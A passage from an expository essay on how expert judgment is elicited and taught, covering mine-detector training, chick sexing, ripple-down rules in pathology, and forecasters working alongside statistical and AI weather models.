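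Hancock also buried nails, wire, cartridge cases and other scrap in the lanes. At the end of training, the typical trainee found every mine but correctly rejected only about 20% of the scrap he found and called the rest mines. In a lane with 9 dummy mines and 30 pieces of scrap, that would produce more than 20 false alarms. An engineer whom the manufacturer considered an expert then searched two of the lanes. He identified all 18 mines and rejected 59 of the 60 pieces of scrap.

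After a week of training, beginners detected mines as well as the expert did but raised far more false alarms. Hancock suggested that the course might teach the radar technique badly, that the trainees might not be able to carry it out, or that the detector might not be able to distinguish some kinds of scrap from mines. The expert's much lower false-alarm rate makes the last explanation unlikely, at least for the scrap in those two lanes.

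Schweitzer and colleagues had already watched the Army teach the course and found many problems. Trainees spent a median of only 8.7 hours of the week searching lanes. Instructors sometimes took a trainee's detector, found the mine themselves and counted it as the trainee's success. They often judged by eye, from several feet away, whether a marker was close enough to a mine. Trainees were more confident when they marked real mines than when they marked scrap, so they had some sense of the difference, but the gap in confidence did not grow with practice. People are unlikely to learn a fine distinction without reliable feedback on their mistakes.

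The distinction may also have been missing from the account of expertise itself. Minkel wrote in 2006 that Staszewski was using a more precise camera system to look for the small differences in technique that let experts tell mines from debris. Even a good account of how experts use an instrument can omit what they notice without it. In *Tracker Mindset for Explosive Device Emplacement*, Schweitzer and Davison (2014) found that people concentrating on a detector's sound were "surprisingly unaware" of visible traces left by whoever buried the mine, and sometimes of the mine itself. They interviewed professional trackers and built a separate course on searching by eye.

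### Learning to sex chicks in a minute

Staszewski's *Cognitive Models of Human Expertise and their Scientific and Practical Value* cites a study of chick sexing as an earlier case in which a model of expert skill helped beginners learn faster. The chick-sexing study also comes closer than the mine-detection project to testing a cue by itself.

Egg producers want to separate male chicks from females as soon as possible, because males eat expensive feed and lay no eggs. A professional chick sexer opens the vent under each chick's tail and looks at it for less than half a second, sorting about 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that in many cases expert sexers claim to have no idea how they decide. One sexer remembered a colleague saying, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel" (quoted from Horsey's paper in Last Word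 on Nothing's *Thank God It's Sexy Friday*).

The psychologist Irving Biederman had tried on and off for almost two decades to see the difference between male and female chicks in a published set of pictures. Then he read a newspaper article about Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years. For *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) watched Carlson sex several hundred chicks, interviewed him, and asked him to circle the important area in each picture. He circled the bead, a bump about the size of a pinhead. The psychologists compared the beads and saw that the males' were convex and the females' were flat or concave. They sketched this contrast, and Carlson agreed that it showed the difference.

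Carlson told them where to look, and they worked out the cue themselves. The question "How do you tell?" might have produced much less. Having experts point to the relevant part of an example is a simple way to elicit a cue without requiring them to put it into words.

To test the cue, Biederman and Shiffrar showed 18 pictures, half of them of males, to 36 students and faculty members with no experience of chick sexing. About half of these people then read a one-page sheet that explained where the bead was and what shape to look for, which took about a minute. Everyone judged the pictures again in a different order. Nobody received feedback on their answers. Five professional sexers judged the same pictures once:

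| | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Beginners who read the sheet | 60.5% | 84% |
| Beginners who didn't | 59.0% | 54.1% |
| Professionals | 72% | |

The beginners had no practice with feedback, so the sheet is by far the most likely cause of their improvement. The two groups came from different universities and weren't assigned at random, which weakens the comparison, but they started with almost the same scores.

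The study also provides evidence that professionals use the same cue, which beginners' improved scores alone could not have shown. Beginners' errors on the pictures correlated weakly with professionals' errors before the beginners read the sheet (0.21) and strongly afterwards (0.82). All five professionals also misjudged one picture of a female whose bead looked convex because of the camera angle, as one would expect if they relied on the bead's shape, even if they believed they were using intuition.

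These results don't show that a minute's reading can replace years of experience. The pictures mostly showed rare and difficult types. When Biederman and Shiffrar weighted the scores by how often each type occurs, the professionals' expected accuracy rose to 84%, compared with 90% for the instructed beginners. Both are still below the 98% that professionals reach at work, where they can change the pressure on a live chick to see the bead move. The beginners also hadn't learned to hold a chick or open its vent, and they didn't have to decide in half a second.

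The professionals said they had needed an average of 2.4 months to reach 95% accuracy and more than three years to reach their best. They spent much of the extra time learning rare types whose beads don't show the usual contrast. One hatchery had paid its sexers one cent for each correct chick and charged them 35 cents for each error, so mistakes on the rare types were expensive. Biederman and Shiffrar thought an album of labeled pictures could speed up this stage. A simple rule may therefore cover most cases, with a collection of exceptions for the rest.

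They also acknowledged that some judgments may not depend on a simple contrast, and that people would then have to weigh many features together. Their method works when one visible feature separates the categories and beginners don't know where to find it.

### What experts leave out when they teach

Specialist schools had been training chick sexers since 1934, yet none of the sexers Biederman and Shiffrar interviewed remembered seeing a simple diagram of the bead. They had learned by sorting live birds while an expert checked their work. Klein and Borders (2016), in *The ShadowBox Approach to Cognitive Skills Training*, point out that few experts have had any training as teachers, which is an obstacle in addition to tacit knowledge.

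Sullivan, Clark and colleagues (2014) measured how much surgeons omit when they teach. They filmed three experts teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation to open an airway through the front of the neck, and compared what the experts said with a full list of steps compiled through cognitive task analysis. On average, the experts left out 51% of the actions, 71% of the clinical knowledge and 73% of the decisions. The sample was tiny, and a list that combines several surgeons' accounts may include steps that a particular surgeon doesn't consider necessary. But the omitted decisions are worrying because decisions are what a beginner is least able to pick up by watching.

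Training based on cognitive task analysis is meant to restore the missing steps. A meta-analysis by Tofel-Grehl and Feldon (2013) found that such training had an average advantage of 0.87 standard deviations over the training it was compared with. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average person with the new training would do better than about 81% of those given the comparison training. This suggests that Staszewski's success was not just luck. The cause of the gains is unclear, though, because people who take the trouble to analyze experts' work may also design better exercises and give more feedback.

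### Comparing trainees' choices with an expert panel's

Good instructors are scarce even when someone has recorded what the experts know. Neil Hintze, a battalion chief in the New York City Fire Department, developed a method, later called ShadowBox, that lets trainees learn from experts who aren't in the room:

1. Trainees read a realistic scenario that stops at several decision points.
2. At each one, they rank a few options, such as which action to take, which goal to put first or which cue to watch, and write down their reasons.
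3. They see how a panel of experts ranked the same options, and why. If the experts disagreed, they see the minority view too.
4. They write down what the experts noticed that they had missed.

The ranking mostly serves to get trainees interested. Klein and Borders think trainees learn mainly from comparing the reasons. The experts explain a particular choice just after making it, and Ericsson and Simon considered that kind of report fairly reliable.

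Hintze tested the method on 29 newly promoted fire officers, who all worked through four scenarios in a day. On the last scenario, those who had seen the experts' answers scored 86.9 for agreement with the panel, compared with 73.6 for those who hadn't. He did not adjust for the officers' starting scores.

Klein and Borders then used ShadowBox to teach Marines how to deal with civilians without provoking hostility. They based the training partly on interviews with 41 police officers and military personnel, many of whom colleagues considered good at this. Marines who saw the panel's answers agreed with its first choice 46% of the time in their first scenario and 59% in their fourth. Those who did the same scenarios without seeing the answers ended at 44%. Soldiers also tried a tablet version, which took them an average of 47 minutes. Their agreement rose from 48% to 58%, but there was no comparison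 group. In both versions some people moved further from the panel, including 10 of the 30 soldiers who used tablets.

Agreement with a panel is a weaker measure than finding a buried mine, because it depends on the quality of the panel's judgment. Klein and Borders started with eight experts for the Marines' scenarios but excluded five because their answers didn't reflect the aim of gaining civilians' trust. Those five had extensive combat experience overseas but had seldom worked cooperatively with civilians. That was a reason to exclude them, but it meant the remaining three counted as experts partly because they agreed with the approach the researchers wanted to teach. Klein and Borders acknowledge that they don't know whether closer agreement improves performance on the job, which someone would have to test by observing the Marines with real civilians.

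## Pathologists who corrected a rule-based system one error at a time

ShadowBox panelists explain their choices in scenarios written in advance, whereas chemical pathologists have given their reasons while working on real reports. These doctors interpret blood tests and similar measurements. A program drafts a comment on a patient's results and a pathologist checks it. If the comment is wrong, she enters the right one and selects the details about this patient that make the difference, and the program adds her answer as a new rule.

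### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

This method came out of frustration with expert systems, programs that apply if-then rules to reach a diagnosis or recommendation. To build one, a specialist called a knowledge engineer questioned an expert, often for many hours, and turned the answers into rules. Experts had little time for this, some were unwilling, and even willing experts couldn't state everything relevant they knew. Developers called this problem the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. *Knowledge Acquisition*, a page on AI researcher Tom Gruber's website, calls it the main reason expert systems never became ubiquitous.

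The rules also needed constant repair. The computer scientist Paul Compton maintained Garvan-ES1, a program that commented on thyroid tests at the Garvan Institute in Sydney and was one of the first medical expert systems in routine use. In *Situated cognition and knowledge acquisition research*, he recalls that its knowledge base doubled over four years while its accuracy rose from 96% to 99.7%. Fixing the last few percent of cases therefore took about as much knowledge as handling all the others. A new rule in such a system can also break cases that the old rules got right, so each repair takes longer as the system grows.

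Compton and his colleague Jansen concluded that knowledge engineers were asking experts for something they could not provide. *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (Richards, 2009) summarizes their view that experts never explain how they reach a conclusion. Instead, they justify it in a way that fits the situation they are in. A pathologist might tell a colleague that a patient's thyroid is overactive "because the TSH is low" and not mention that the patient takes no thyroid medication, since both of them can see that. If an engineer writes down "low TSH means an overactive thyroid", the rule will fail on some patients who do take it.

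"Never" is too strong, since Morris and colleagues found fairly accurate self-reports. But Compton's method relies only on the weaker assumption that an expert looking at two particular cases can point to a relevant difference between them.

### How ripple-down rules work

Compton and Jansen called their method ripple-down rules. The program stores each rule together with the case that prompted it, known as the rule's cornerstone case. The original version works like this:

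1. A new case starts at a default rule that applies to everything and usually gives no comment.
2. The program tests the exceptions to that rule in order until one applies, then tests the exceptions to that one, and so on. The last rule that applied supplies the comment.
3. The expert reads the comment. If she accepts it, the rules stay as they are.
4. If she rejects it, she enters the correct comment. The program lists the differences between this case and the cornerstone case of the rule that went wrong.
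5. She picks the difference, or differences, that justify the new comment.
6. The program attaches her new rule as an exception to the faulty one and stores the new case as its cornerstone.

Nobody edits or deletes the old rules. *Human-Centric Goal Reasoning with Ripple-Down Rules* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of repair. If a rule gives a wrong answer, it is too general, and the expert adds an exception to it. If no rule gives an answer, the expert adds an alternative that the program tries when the existing conditions fail.

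This invented example uses cutoffs from one laboratory's rules, quoted in *Auto-Validation with RippleDown* (Compton, 2013). TSH is a hormone that stimulates the thyroid gland, and the body usually makes less of it when it has too much thyroid hormone. FT4 measures thyroid hormone itself. A TSH below 0.35 is low, and an FT4 above 23 is high. The program starts with a default rule and a second rule that suggests an overactive thyroid if TSH is low. It stored the second rule with patient A.

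| | Patient A | Patient B | Patient C |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSH (mU/L) | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| FT4 (pmol/L) | 35 | 19 | 21 |
| Takes thyroxine | No | Yes | Yes |
| Past thyroid cancer | No | No | Yes |
| Program's comment | Overactive thyroid | Overactive thyroid | Thyroxine dose may be too high |
| Pathologist's comment | Overactive thyroid | Thyroxine dose may be too high | Low TSH is intended |

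Patient B's report gets the same comment as patient A's, and the pathologist rejects it. B takes thyroxine, which is thyroid hormone in tablet form, so the low TSH probably means the dose is too high. The program lists two ways B differs from A, the thyroxine and a normal FT4, and the pathologist picks the thyroxine.

When patient C's report arrives, this new rule produces another wrong comment. After thyroid cancer, doctors often prescribe enough thyroxine to keep TSH low on purpose, because TSH can stimulate any remaining cancer cells. The program now compares C with B, whose rule was at fault, and the pathologist picks the history of cancer. The rules have become:

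```
No comment
  except if TSH is below 0.35: overactive thyroid
    except if the patient takes thyroxine: dose may be too high
      except if the patient has had thyroid cancer: low TSH is intended
```

The pathologist did not have to define an overactive thyroid, or think of cancer patients when she corrected B's report. Patient A's comment can't have changed, because A does not take thyroxine. But the method protects only the stored cases. A patient who takes thyroxine and really has an overactive thyroid would have received the right comment before the first correction, and would now get the wrong one until somebody noticed.

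### Asking at the moment of the error

A pathologist correcting a report has the results in front of her, whereas the nurses Militello interviewed had to rely on memory. She also doesn't yet know how the patient will fare, so hindsight can't bias her answer.

Nisbett and Wilson's work suggests that she may still give a reason that isn't what made her suspicious. In the example, "FT4 is normal" would have separated B from A just as well as "takes thyroxine", and the program could not have identified the better reason. Ripple-down rules tolerate such mistakes because a badly chosen feature will eventually produce another wrong comment, which can be corrected in the same way, but only if someone who can recognize the error reads it.

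### PEIRS and its successors

The first ripple-down rules system in routine clinical use was PEIRS, the Pathology Expert Interpretative Reporting System, at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, an appendix to a book by Compton and Byeong Ho Kang, gives its history. PEIRS ran from 1991 to 1995 and grew to about 2,000 rules. One chemical pathology registrar, a doctor training in the specialty, built all of them, but only about 200 before routine use began. The laboratory issued about 500 reports a day. PEIRS supplied comments for about 100 of them, and a pathologist checked those comments. Before PEIRS, the hospital's automatic comments were generic remarks triggered by results outside the normal range.

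PEIRS went out of use because the hospital installed a new information system that couldn't exchange cases with it. Members of the group then founded a company, Pacific Knowledge Systems, now called Beamtree. According to the appendix, its software runs at more than 90 sites with over 800 knowledge bases, the largest of which has about 16,000 rules. Pathologists build the knowledge bases themselves after a few days of training.

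Adding rules takes very little time. *RDR slides*, from the University of New South Wales, reports that seven knowledge bases at a very large private pathology practice interpreted 6,302,456 cases, and that pathologists added 16,558 rules to them in 353 hours. That is 77 seconds per rule, and one rule for roughly every 380 cases. Another knowledge base grew to 3,000 rules over eight years, taking about 28 hours of work in the first year and about 10 hours or less in each later year. *Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition* (2011) analyzes the company's logs and finds that the age and size of a knowledge base don't affect how quickly experts can add to it. According to the appendix, this is because a pathologist who wants a new rule has already spotted the feature that calls for it, so she only has to select it.

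### How often the comments are wrong

Compton's 2013 paper covers 7.5 million reports from 12 laboratories over six months of 2011. The software sent out 85.4% of them without anyone checking them first. Pathologists allow this for a type of report once they have seen its comment go out unchanged often enough. They can still have the software pick a random share of those reports for checking.

Staff changed 9.7% of the reports they checked, but the pathologists in charge of the rules added new rules for only 0.3%. Compton considers 0.3% the best measure of genuine errors, because staff also change reports to adjust the wording or to remove notes meant for the laboratory. That figure could easily be too low, because someone can correct a report without asking for a new rule, and people used to good comments may stop reading them carefully, as Shah feared doctors would. Compton also owns a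 small share of the company.

Correction rates are hard to interpret because they may fall when experts become less inclined to make corrections, even if the program hasn't improved. Staff at first changed about 7% of the reports from one knowledge base, and after seven new rules they changed almost none. The rate rose again when the laboratory began sending out about half the reports unchecked, leaving staff to check the harder ones, and the pathologists wrote 43 more rules. The rate later fell to zero without any new rules. Compton suspects that staff had decided their small changes weren't worth making.

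To calculate a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, someone has to decide independently which reports needed a human check. Compton cites a study that did this for Valab, a competing system whose rules decide directly whether to release a result. Experts reviewed 591 blood reports and agreed that 13.9% should be held back. Valab released 56.5% of all the reports, including 29.3% of those the experts agreed to hold back. It therefore caught about 71% of the reports that needed checking and needlessly held back about 39% of the rest. Individually, the experts would have released anywhere from 75% to 95% of the reports. Compton gives no comparable figures for his own system, so its higher release rate doesn't show that it is better than Valab at picking out doubtful reports.

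An IBM project offers better evidence of transfer. According to the appendix, researchers compared ripple-down rules with three other methods, some of them statistical, for cleaning up Indian street addresses. All four worked about equally well on addresses from the part of India that supplied the training data. On addresses from the whole country, the ripple-down rules did much better, presumably because a person who writes a rule knows what an address should look like. But the researchers had also supplied dictionaries and some starting rules, so corrections were not the only source of that knowledge.

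### Where the method falls short

A pathologist can base a rule only on something in the record. PEIRS could use the last five sets of results and simple calculations on them, such as an average or a net change. The later commercial software also lets users define their own features. But a nurse who rejected a comment because of the "look of the baby" would find nothing in the record to base a rule on. A record can also contain too much. Richards reports that many later systems dropped the list of differences because it had become too long for experts to review.

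Repetition was especially a problem for PEIRS because it could reach only one conclusion per case. If a patient had both a thyroid problem and a kidney problem, the registrar had to write a combined comment, and other combinations needed their own rules. Later versions apply every rule that fits and can give several comments at once. A new rule in these versions has to exclude all the stored cases that should not receive its comment, but experts usually arrived at a precise enough rule after comparing two or three cases. Several rules can also produce the same mistake, so the commercial software automatically copies a correction to one rule to the others.

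The most serious limit is that the rules cover only errors that someone has already seen. In *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits*, Compton, Preston and colleagues give the possibly apocryphal example of a program that diagnoses pregnancy in a man because no one told it that only women become pregnant. Their remedy was to record the range of values that had occurred with each rule and warn the expert whenever a case fell outside it. A rule that had applied only to women would trigger a warning the first time it applied to a man.

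In an early test, the researchers rebuilt 600 rules of a medical system by hand. The warnings caught every error, but about 40% of cases triggered a warning unnecessarily. A later evaluation used larger datasets and replaced the human experts with programs, and the warnings caught many but not all errors. One reason is that the method checks each value separately. If a rule has applied to some patients with a high TSH and to others with a high FT4, a patient with both will not trigger a warning, even though the combination is unusual.

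Pacific Knowledge Systems has a simpler safeguard. Its user guide, *RippleDown Knowledge Builder Ver 8.1* (2019), states that an expert reviews the first report of each kind before release. This review catches new kinds of comments but may miss a familiar comment applied to the wrong patient.

### Correcting language models by exception

The same method can correct a system that has no rules of its own. *Paul Compton's home page* calls this a wrapper. The underlying system's answer stands unless an expert's exception overrides it. In 2009, Compton and his colleagues applied the idea to software that detects duplicate invoices, and in 2023 they applied it to machine-learning models of credit risk. The underlying system could also be a language model, and several recent projects use parts of the approach.

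*Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (2026) tests whether corrections carry over to new questions. The researchers gave a system the correct values for 299 questions about clinical trials. The system used these to write 24 small programs for deriving values from the data, and it also stored 72 approved queries for selecting trials. On 1,201 other questions, the share of answer tables that were entirely correct rose from 52.6% to 68.5%, and the accuracy of individual derived values from 84.6% to 92.6%. Trial selection did not improve, so the gain came from the 24 programs.

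This is good evidence that corrections can transfer, and unlike the pathology figures, it comes from a held-out test. But the corrections were simulated from reference answers. No expert said what was wrong with an answer, and the system inferred the rules itself.

*RuleChef* and *RIMRULE* also leave most of the rule-writing to a language model. *RuleChef* (2026) instructs the model to write text-processing rules that handle every correction users have made. People can edit the rules, and the system can be set to consult the model for an answer only when no rule applies. Unlike ripple-down rules, *RuleChef* may rewrite or replace old rules when it updates the set. In *RIMRULE* (2026), a model studies cases where an AI agent misused software tools and writes general rules for avoiding similar mistakes. In *RvLLM*, by contrast, specialists use a purpose-built language to write constraints for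 checking a model's outputs. This is closer to the older practice of asking experts for rules, although the language is meant to make it less work.

When a model writes the rule, the expert gets more done in the same time, but she no longer chooses the feature that justifies the correction, which is the step Compton and Jansen built their method around. A model that learns only that patient B's comment was wrong might base its rule on the normal FT4 or B's age. The pathologist picked the thyroxine because she knew what it does to TSH. Her choice was also easy to record, because the laboratory already had a field for medication. An essay or a research summary from a chatbot has no such fields, so before an expert could correct it this way, someone would have to decide which features of the text a program should look for.

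## Weather forecasters who judge when a computer forecast is going wrong

A weather forecast, unlike a chatbot's essay, consists of numbers in fixed fields, such as tomorrow's highest temperature at a particular airport. Forecasters have worked with computer models for decades. Traditional models use the equations of physics to calculate how the atmosphere will change from its current state. Forecasters call the results guidance, and they decide every day how far to follow it. *It was only a guess…* (1986) argued that a forecaster had to be able to decide "when and how the model is erring in a particular run".

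A forecaster who overrules the model about tomorrow's temperature finds out the next day whether she was right. Few of the experts in the earlier cases got such quick and reliable feedback. Records of forecasts and observed weather also let weather services measure how much people improve on the models, and let statisticians correct a model's errors without interviewing forecasters.

### What experts do besides reading the model

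Rebecca Pliske, Beth Crandall and Gary Klein interviewed forecasters and found that experts form their own picture of the weather before reading the model's forecast, which gives them something to compare it with. Hoffman also studied forecasters. His questions about recent cases include when the forecaster looked at the model's forecast, how she knew whether to trust it, and what information she needed to modify it.

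A training slide from the Weather Prediction Center, a national forecasting office in the United States, lists three requirements for using a model intelligently:

- Compare the model's starting state with observations. If the model starts with a storm in the wrong place, its later positions for the storm are suspect too.
- Know the model's characteristic errors, which may vary with the season and the type of weather.
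- Understand roughly how the model simplifies the physics, and how this could spoil a forecast.

Experts also remember many past cases, including their own failures, and tell colleagues about them, according to McCarthy's review of *Minding the Weather*, by Hoffman and four colleagues. Daipha's *Masters of Uncertainty* describes such exchanges in one forecast office. At the end of a shift, the departing forecaster uses the screens to justify her decisions to her replacement, and the two often end up discussing the models' recent performance and similar past events. Collins and Thorne thought language models were missing this sort of conversation.

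Some cues are very local. One of Hoffman's forecasters looked toward downtown and counted the floors she could see below the fog. If the tenth floor was still hidden at 10 a.m., she expected pilots to be grounded until after lunch. She could state this rule exactly, but Hoffman doubted anyone would allow it in a formal procedure.

Relying too heavily on the model seems to weaken these skills. McCarthy describes Project Phoenix, a Canadian experiment which found that dependence on models was hurting forecasters' performance. They improved after the weather service retrained them. McCarthy co-founded the project, and he gives no scores in his review, so it is hard to tell how much they improved.

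### Correcting the usual errors with statistics

In 1972 Glahn and Lowry published a method called model output statistics, or MOS. The National Weather Service has used it to issue guidance for decades and, as Huntemann explains, routinely compares its forecasters' scores with the results. In its basic form, MOS is a regression:

T = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

T is the corrected forecast of, for example, the day's highest temperature. The x's are predictors, mostly model outputs such as temperature and wind speed. Statisticians choose the b's that minimize the sum of the squared differences between T and the observed temperature over a large set of past forecasts. They can fit separate equations for different places, seasons and lead times (how far ahead the forecast looks).

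Suppose a model's map is too coarse to include a valley where cold air collects on calm winter days. The model is therefore too warm there, but only when there is little wind. In this invented example, the regression gives T = −8 + 1.0 × (model temperature in °F) + 0.5 × (model wind in mph).

| | Calm day | Windy day | Calm day after unexpected snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's temperature | 45°F | 45°F | 45°F |
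| Model's wind | 4 mph | 16 mph | 4 mph |
| MOS forecast | 39°F | 45°F | 39°F |
| Observed temperature | 39°F | 45°F | 29°F |

A local forecaster might have known for years that the model was too warm on calm days. The equation corrects for this without her input. But it has no term for overnight snow missing from the model's starting state, and there may be too few such days on record to fit one. A forecaster who sees the snow out of the window can lower the forecast of 39.

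The Weather Prediction Center also used a simpler correction, described by Novak, Bailey and colleagues (2014), in *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center*. A program keeps a running estimate of the model's bias at each place and updates it every day:

new bias = 0.98 × old bias + 0.02 × latest error

The program gives the old bias a weight of 98% and the latest error a weight of 2%, so one unusual day barely changes the correction. If the old bias is 3°F too warm and the latest forecast was 5°F too warm, the new bias is 2.94 + 0.10 = 3.04°F, which the program subtracts from the next forecast. The program also adapts slowly when the model changes. If an update removed the 3°F bias, the program would still subtract about 1.5°F after 34 days.

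### How much forecasters improve on the guidance

Novak and colleagues compared the Center's forecasts with several kinds of guidance, including ensembles, which combine many model runs to even out individual errors. For rain, they used the threat score, which is the number of hits divided by the total of hits, misses and false alarms. It doesn't count correct forecasts of dry days, which are usually easy. For temperature, they used the average size of the error.

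| Human forecast | Guidance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 inch of rain, day 1 | Two American models, uncorrected | Humans 20–40% better |
| At least 1 inch of rain, day 1 | European model, uncorrected | Humans 5–15% better |
| Highest temperature, days 3–7 | MOS available 8 hours before the human forecast | Humans 7–9% better |
| Highest temperature, days 3–7 | MOS available 4 hours after the human forecast | Humans 4–5% better |
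| At least 1 inch of rain, days 1 and 3 | Bias-corrected ensemble, 2012 | About equal |
| Highest temperature, days 5–7 | Bias-corrected European ensemble, 2012 | Humans worse |

The forecasters stayed ahead of uncorrected models for a long time. The threat score of the Global Forecast System (GFS), the main American global model, rose from 0.14 in 1993 to 0.25 in 2012, but the forecasters improved along with it. At its long-term rate of improvement, the GFS would have needed about 13 more years to match their 2012 score, compared with 14 years in a similar calculation for 2001. For temperature, the forecasters' lead over statistical guidance shrank over 30 years, although it grew again after 2005, possibly because they had new tools for blending models and better access to the European model.

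By 2012, however, correcting and combining the output of many models gave forecasts at least as good as the forecasters' own. Forecasters can reduce their average error by toning down details that are too uncertain to predict, and ECMWF's *Comparison of deterministic forecasts generated by computer models and manual methods* describes this as part of their job. Averaging an ensemble has much the same effect. Averaging and bias correction together seem to have replaced much of what forecasters contributed to accuracy on ordinary days.

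Forecasting unusual days is harder to automate because there are few past examples to learn from. When the Center's forecasters changed a MOS temperature by 8°F or more, they usually moved it in the right direction and reduced the error by about 15% on average, compared with about 5% for small changes. This suggests they could recognize when MOS was badly wrong. But they could also see other models, so they may sometimes have noticed only that MOS disagreed with a better forecast, not anything in the weather itself.

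For rain of 3 inches or more in a day, forecasters clearly beat individual models one day ahead but had little or no advantage three days ahead. Even one day ahead, the corrected ensemble did about as well as the forecasters. Novak and colleagues therefore thought it premature to claim that humans were superior. They noted, though, that seasonal averages can hide the value of a few important decisions, such as discarding a model run that contains a tropical cyclone that doesn't exist, or recognizing that a freeze is coming. They also cited a concern that people will lose the ability to make these decisions as more of the work is automated.

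### Hurricane forecasters and AI models

AI weather models raised the standard again. They use patterns learned from decades of past weather instead of solving physical equations. In 2025 the US National Hurricane Center used them in its real-time work for the first time, including one from Google DeepMind. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compares the DeepMind model's errors that season with those of the official human forecasts, the GFS and a "corrected consensus", which combines several models and adjusts for their past biases. A storm's track is the path of its center, and its intensity is its maximum wind speed.

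| Average error | Official forecast | DeepMind | Corrected consensus | GFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic track, 2 days ahead (nautical miles) | 49.2 | 41.4 | 52.5 | 78.9 |
| Atlantic track, 5 days | 168.5 | 173.1 | 162.4 | 362.3 |
| Eastern Pacific track, 2 days | 41.1 | 38.7 | 43.2 | 54.5 |
| Eastern Pacific track, 5 days | 111.9 | 87.3 | 121.3 | 159.1 |
| Atlantic intensity, 2 days (knots) | 13.1 | 12.3 | 14.9 | 20.2 |
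| Atlantic intensity, 5 days | 20.4 | 21.9 | 21.3 | 32.2 |
| Eastern Pacific intensity, 2 days | 10.3 | 11.5 | 10.6 | 15.3 |
| Eastern Pacific intensity, 5 days | 14.2 | 16.7 | 14.1 | 18.5 |

The official forecasts were far better than the GFS in every row. Whether they beat DeepMind depended on the variable and the lead time. For Atlantic storm tracks two days ahead, the official error was 19% larger than DeepMind's, so forecasters would have done better on average by copying the model. They couldn't have known that in the model's first season, and some AI forecasts weren't reliably available in time. The five-day comparison included only 59 Atlantic forecasts, so a few storms could have changed the ranking.

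People did best on intensity at very short range. Twelve hours ahead, the official forecast error was 6.1 knots in the Atlantic and 5.4 in the eastern Pacific, compared with 7.1 and 6.3 for DeepMind's model. At that range, a forecaster can make good use of the latest observations of the storm. Official forecasts in 2023–25 also detected rapid intensification (an increase in a storm's winds of at least 30 knots in a day) more often than the real-time models in the comparison. DeepMind's model was in use for only the last of those three seasons.

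*New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, October 2026) reported that DeepMind's track forecasts for the season were still more accurate than the official ones. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reported that DeepMind's intensity forecasts were about as accurate as the official ones through early September, and that the corrected consensus was more accurate than both.

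These comparisons no longer show what people would achieve without AI, because official forecasters now consult the AI models. For example, the GFS wrongly predicted that Hurricane Melissa would turn away before it reached Jamaica. The official forecast made four days before landfall had the track right to within 11 nautical miles, the National Hurricane Center later reported. But Wallace Hogsett, the Center's science officer at the time, said in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* that AI models had identified the likely track very early. So it is hard to tell how much of the official forecast's accuracy came from the forecasters' own doubts about the GFS.

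### Whether the old cues still work

Comparing a model's starting state with observations should still be useful. DeepMind's hurricane model starts from the European center's estimate of the current atmosphere, so an error in that estimate can affect its forecast too. But forecasters may have to learn what effect a particular error has, since it might affect a model without physical equations differently than a model that uses them.

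Knowing how a model simplifies the physics helps much less when the model doesn't solve the equations. In *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026), Lowry said that forecasters don't know why an AI model gets a forecast right or wrong. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, said this made them "a little uncomfortable". James Franklin, a former branch chief at the National Hurricane Center, told Michigan Public (2025) that these models find patterns too subtle for a person to extract. If he is right, a forecaster may see nothing wrong with a bad forecast, or may reject a good one because she can't see the reason for it.

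Forecasters can partly substitute knowledge of how a model was trained for knowledge of its physics. In 2025 the European center's AI model predicted hurricane tracks very well but had essentially no skill at predicting intensity. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) attributes much of this weakness to coarse training data and a training method that minimizes average error, which make the model weaken hurricanes too quickly. DeepMind avoided the problem by adding records of past hurricanes' intensity to its training data. A forecaster who knows this can distrust the European model's wind speeds without distrusting DeepMind's.

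Forecasters' knowledge of a model's habitual errors now goes out of date faster. Lowry told Meszaros that AI models get updates within months or even weeks, while traditional models get them once a year at most. Google updated the software that tracks storms in DeepMind's forecasts in September 2025, in the middle of the hurricane season. Some errors may disappear before a forecaster has seen them often enough to recognize them. Readers who try to spot machine-written text face the same problem when a new language model appears. The simple running correction would also have trouble, since it takes more than a month to adjust halfway to a new bias.

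Because AI models run quickly, developers can test each new version on many past storms and give forecasters a list of its typical errors. The test should leave out storms from the training data, because the model may do unusually well on them. More than 200 specialists met in October 2025 to discuss how to evaluate AI models before weather services rely on them, according to WMO's *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence Weather Prediction* (2025).

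Another possible cue is a storm unlike any in the record. ForecastWatch's *AI Models Struggle with Extreme Weather Events* describes research on whether AI models can predict extremes absent from their training data, and suggests that they do poorly. That would be a reason to trust them less in unprecedented weather, but Melissa was one of the strongest storms of 2025 and DeepMind predicted its track very well. Forecasters would need to know which kinds of unfamiliar weather make the models less accurate.

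Disagreement between models may be a more useful warning. Hogsett said that AI and physics-based models make different types of errors, which helps forecasters judge the range of possible outcomes. Before Hurricane Isaias hit Florida in October 2026, the American and European physics-based ensembles both predicted landfall too far west and at least a day late. The AI models predicted landfall farther east and sooner. The agreement between the two physics-based ensembles would have misled a forecaster who took it as confirmation. Agreement among AI models can also mislead, since many of them learned from the same historical data and may share its faults.

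## Radiologists and nurses shown wrong AI advice

Radiologists form an impression of a mammogram, or breast X-ray, almost as soon as it appears, much as expert forecasters form their own picture of the weather before they read a model's forecast. In WBUR's *Radiologists Can Detect Subtle Breast Cancer In Split Second, Study Finds* (2016), the vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe recalled what radiologists and other people who search images for a living had told him: "Sometimes when the image comes up, I just know it's bad." Wolfe and his colleagues found that these impressions are informative. Other researchers have tested whether experts hold on to their own judgment when an AI system gives them a wrong answer.

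### What radiologists see in half a second

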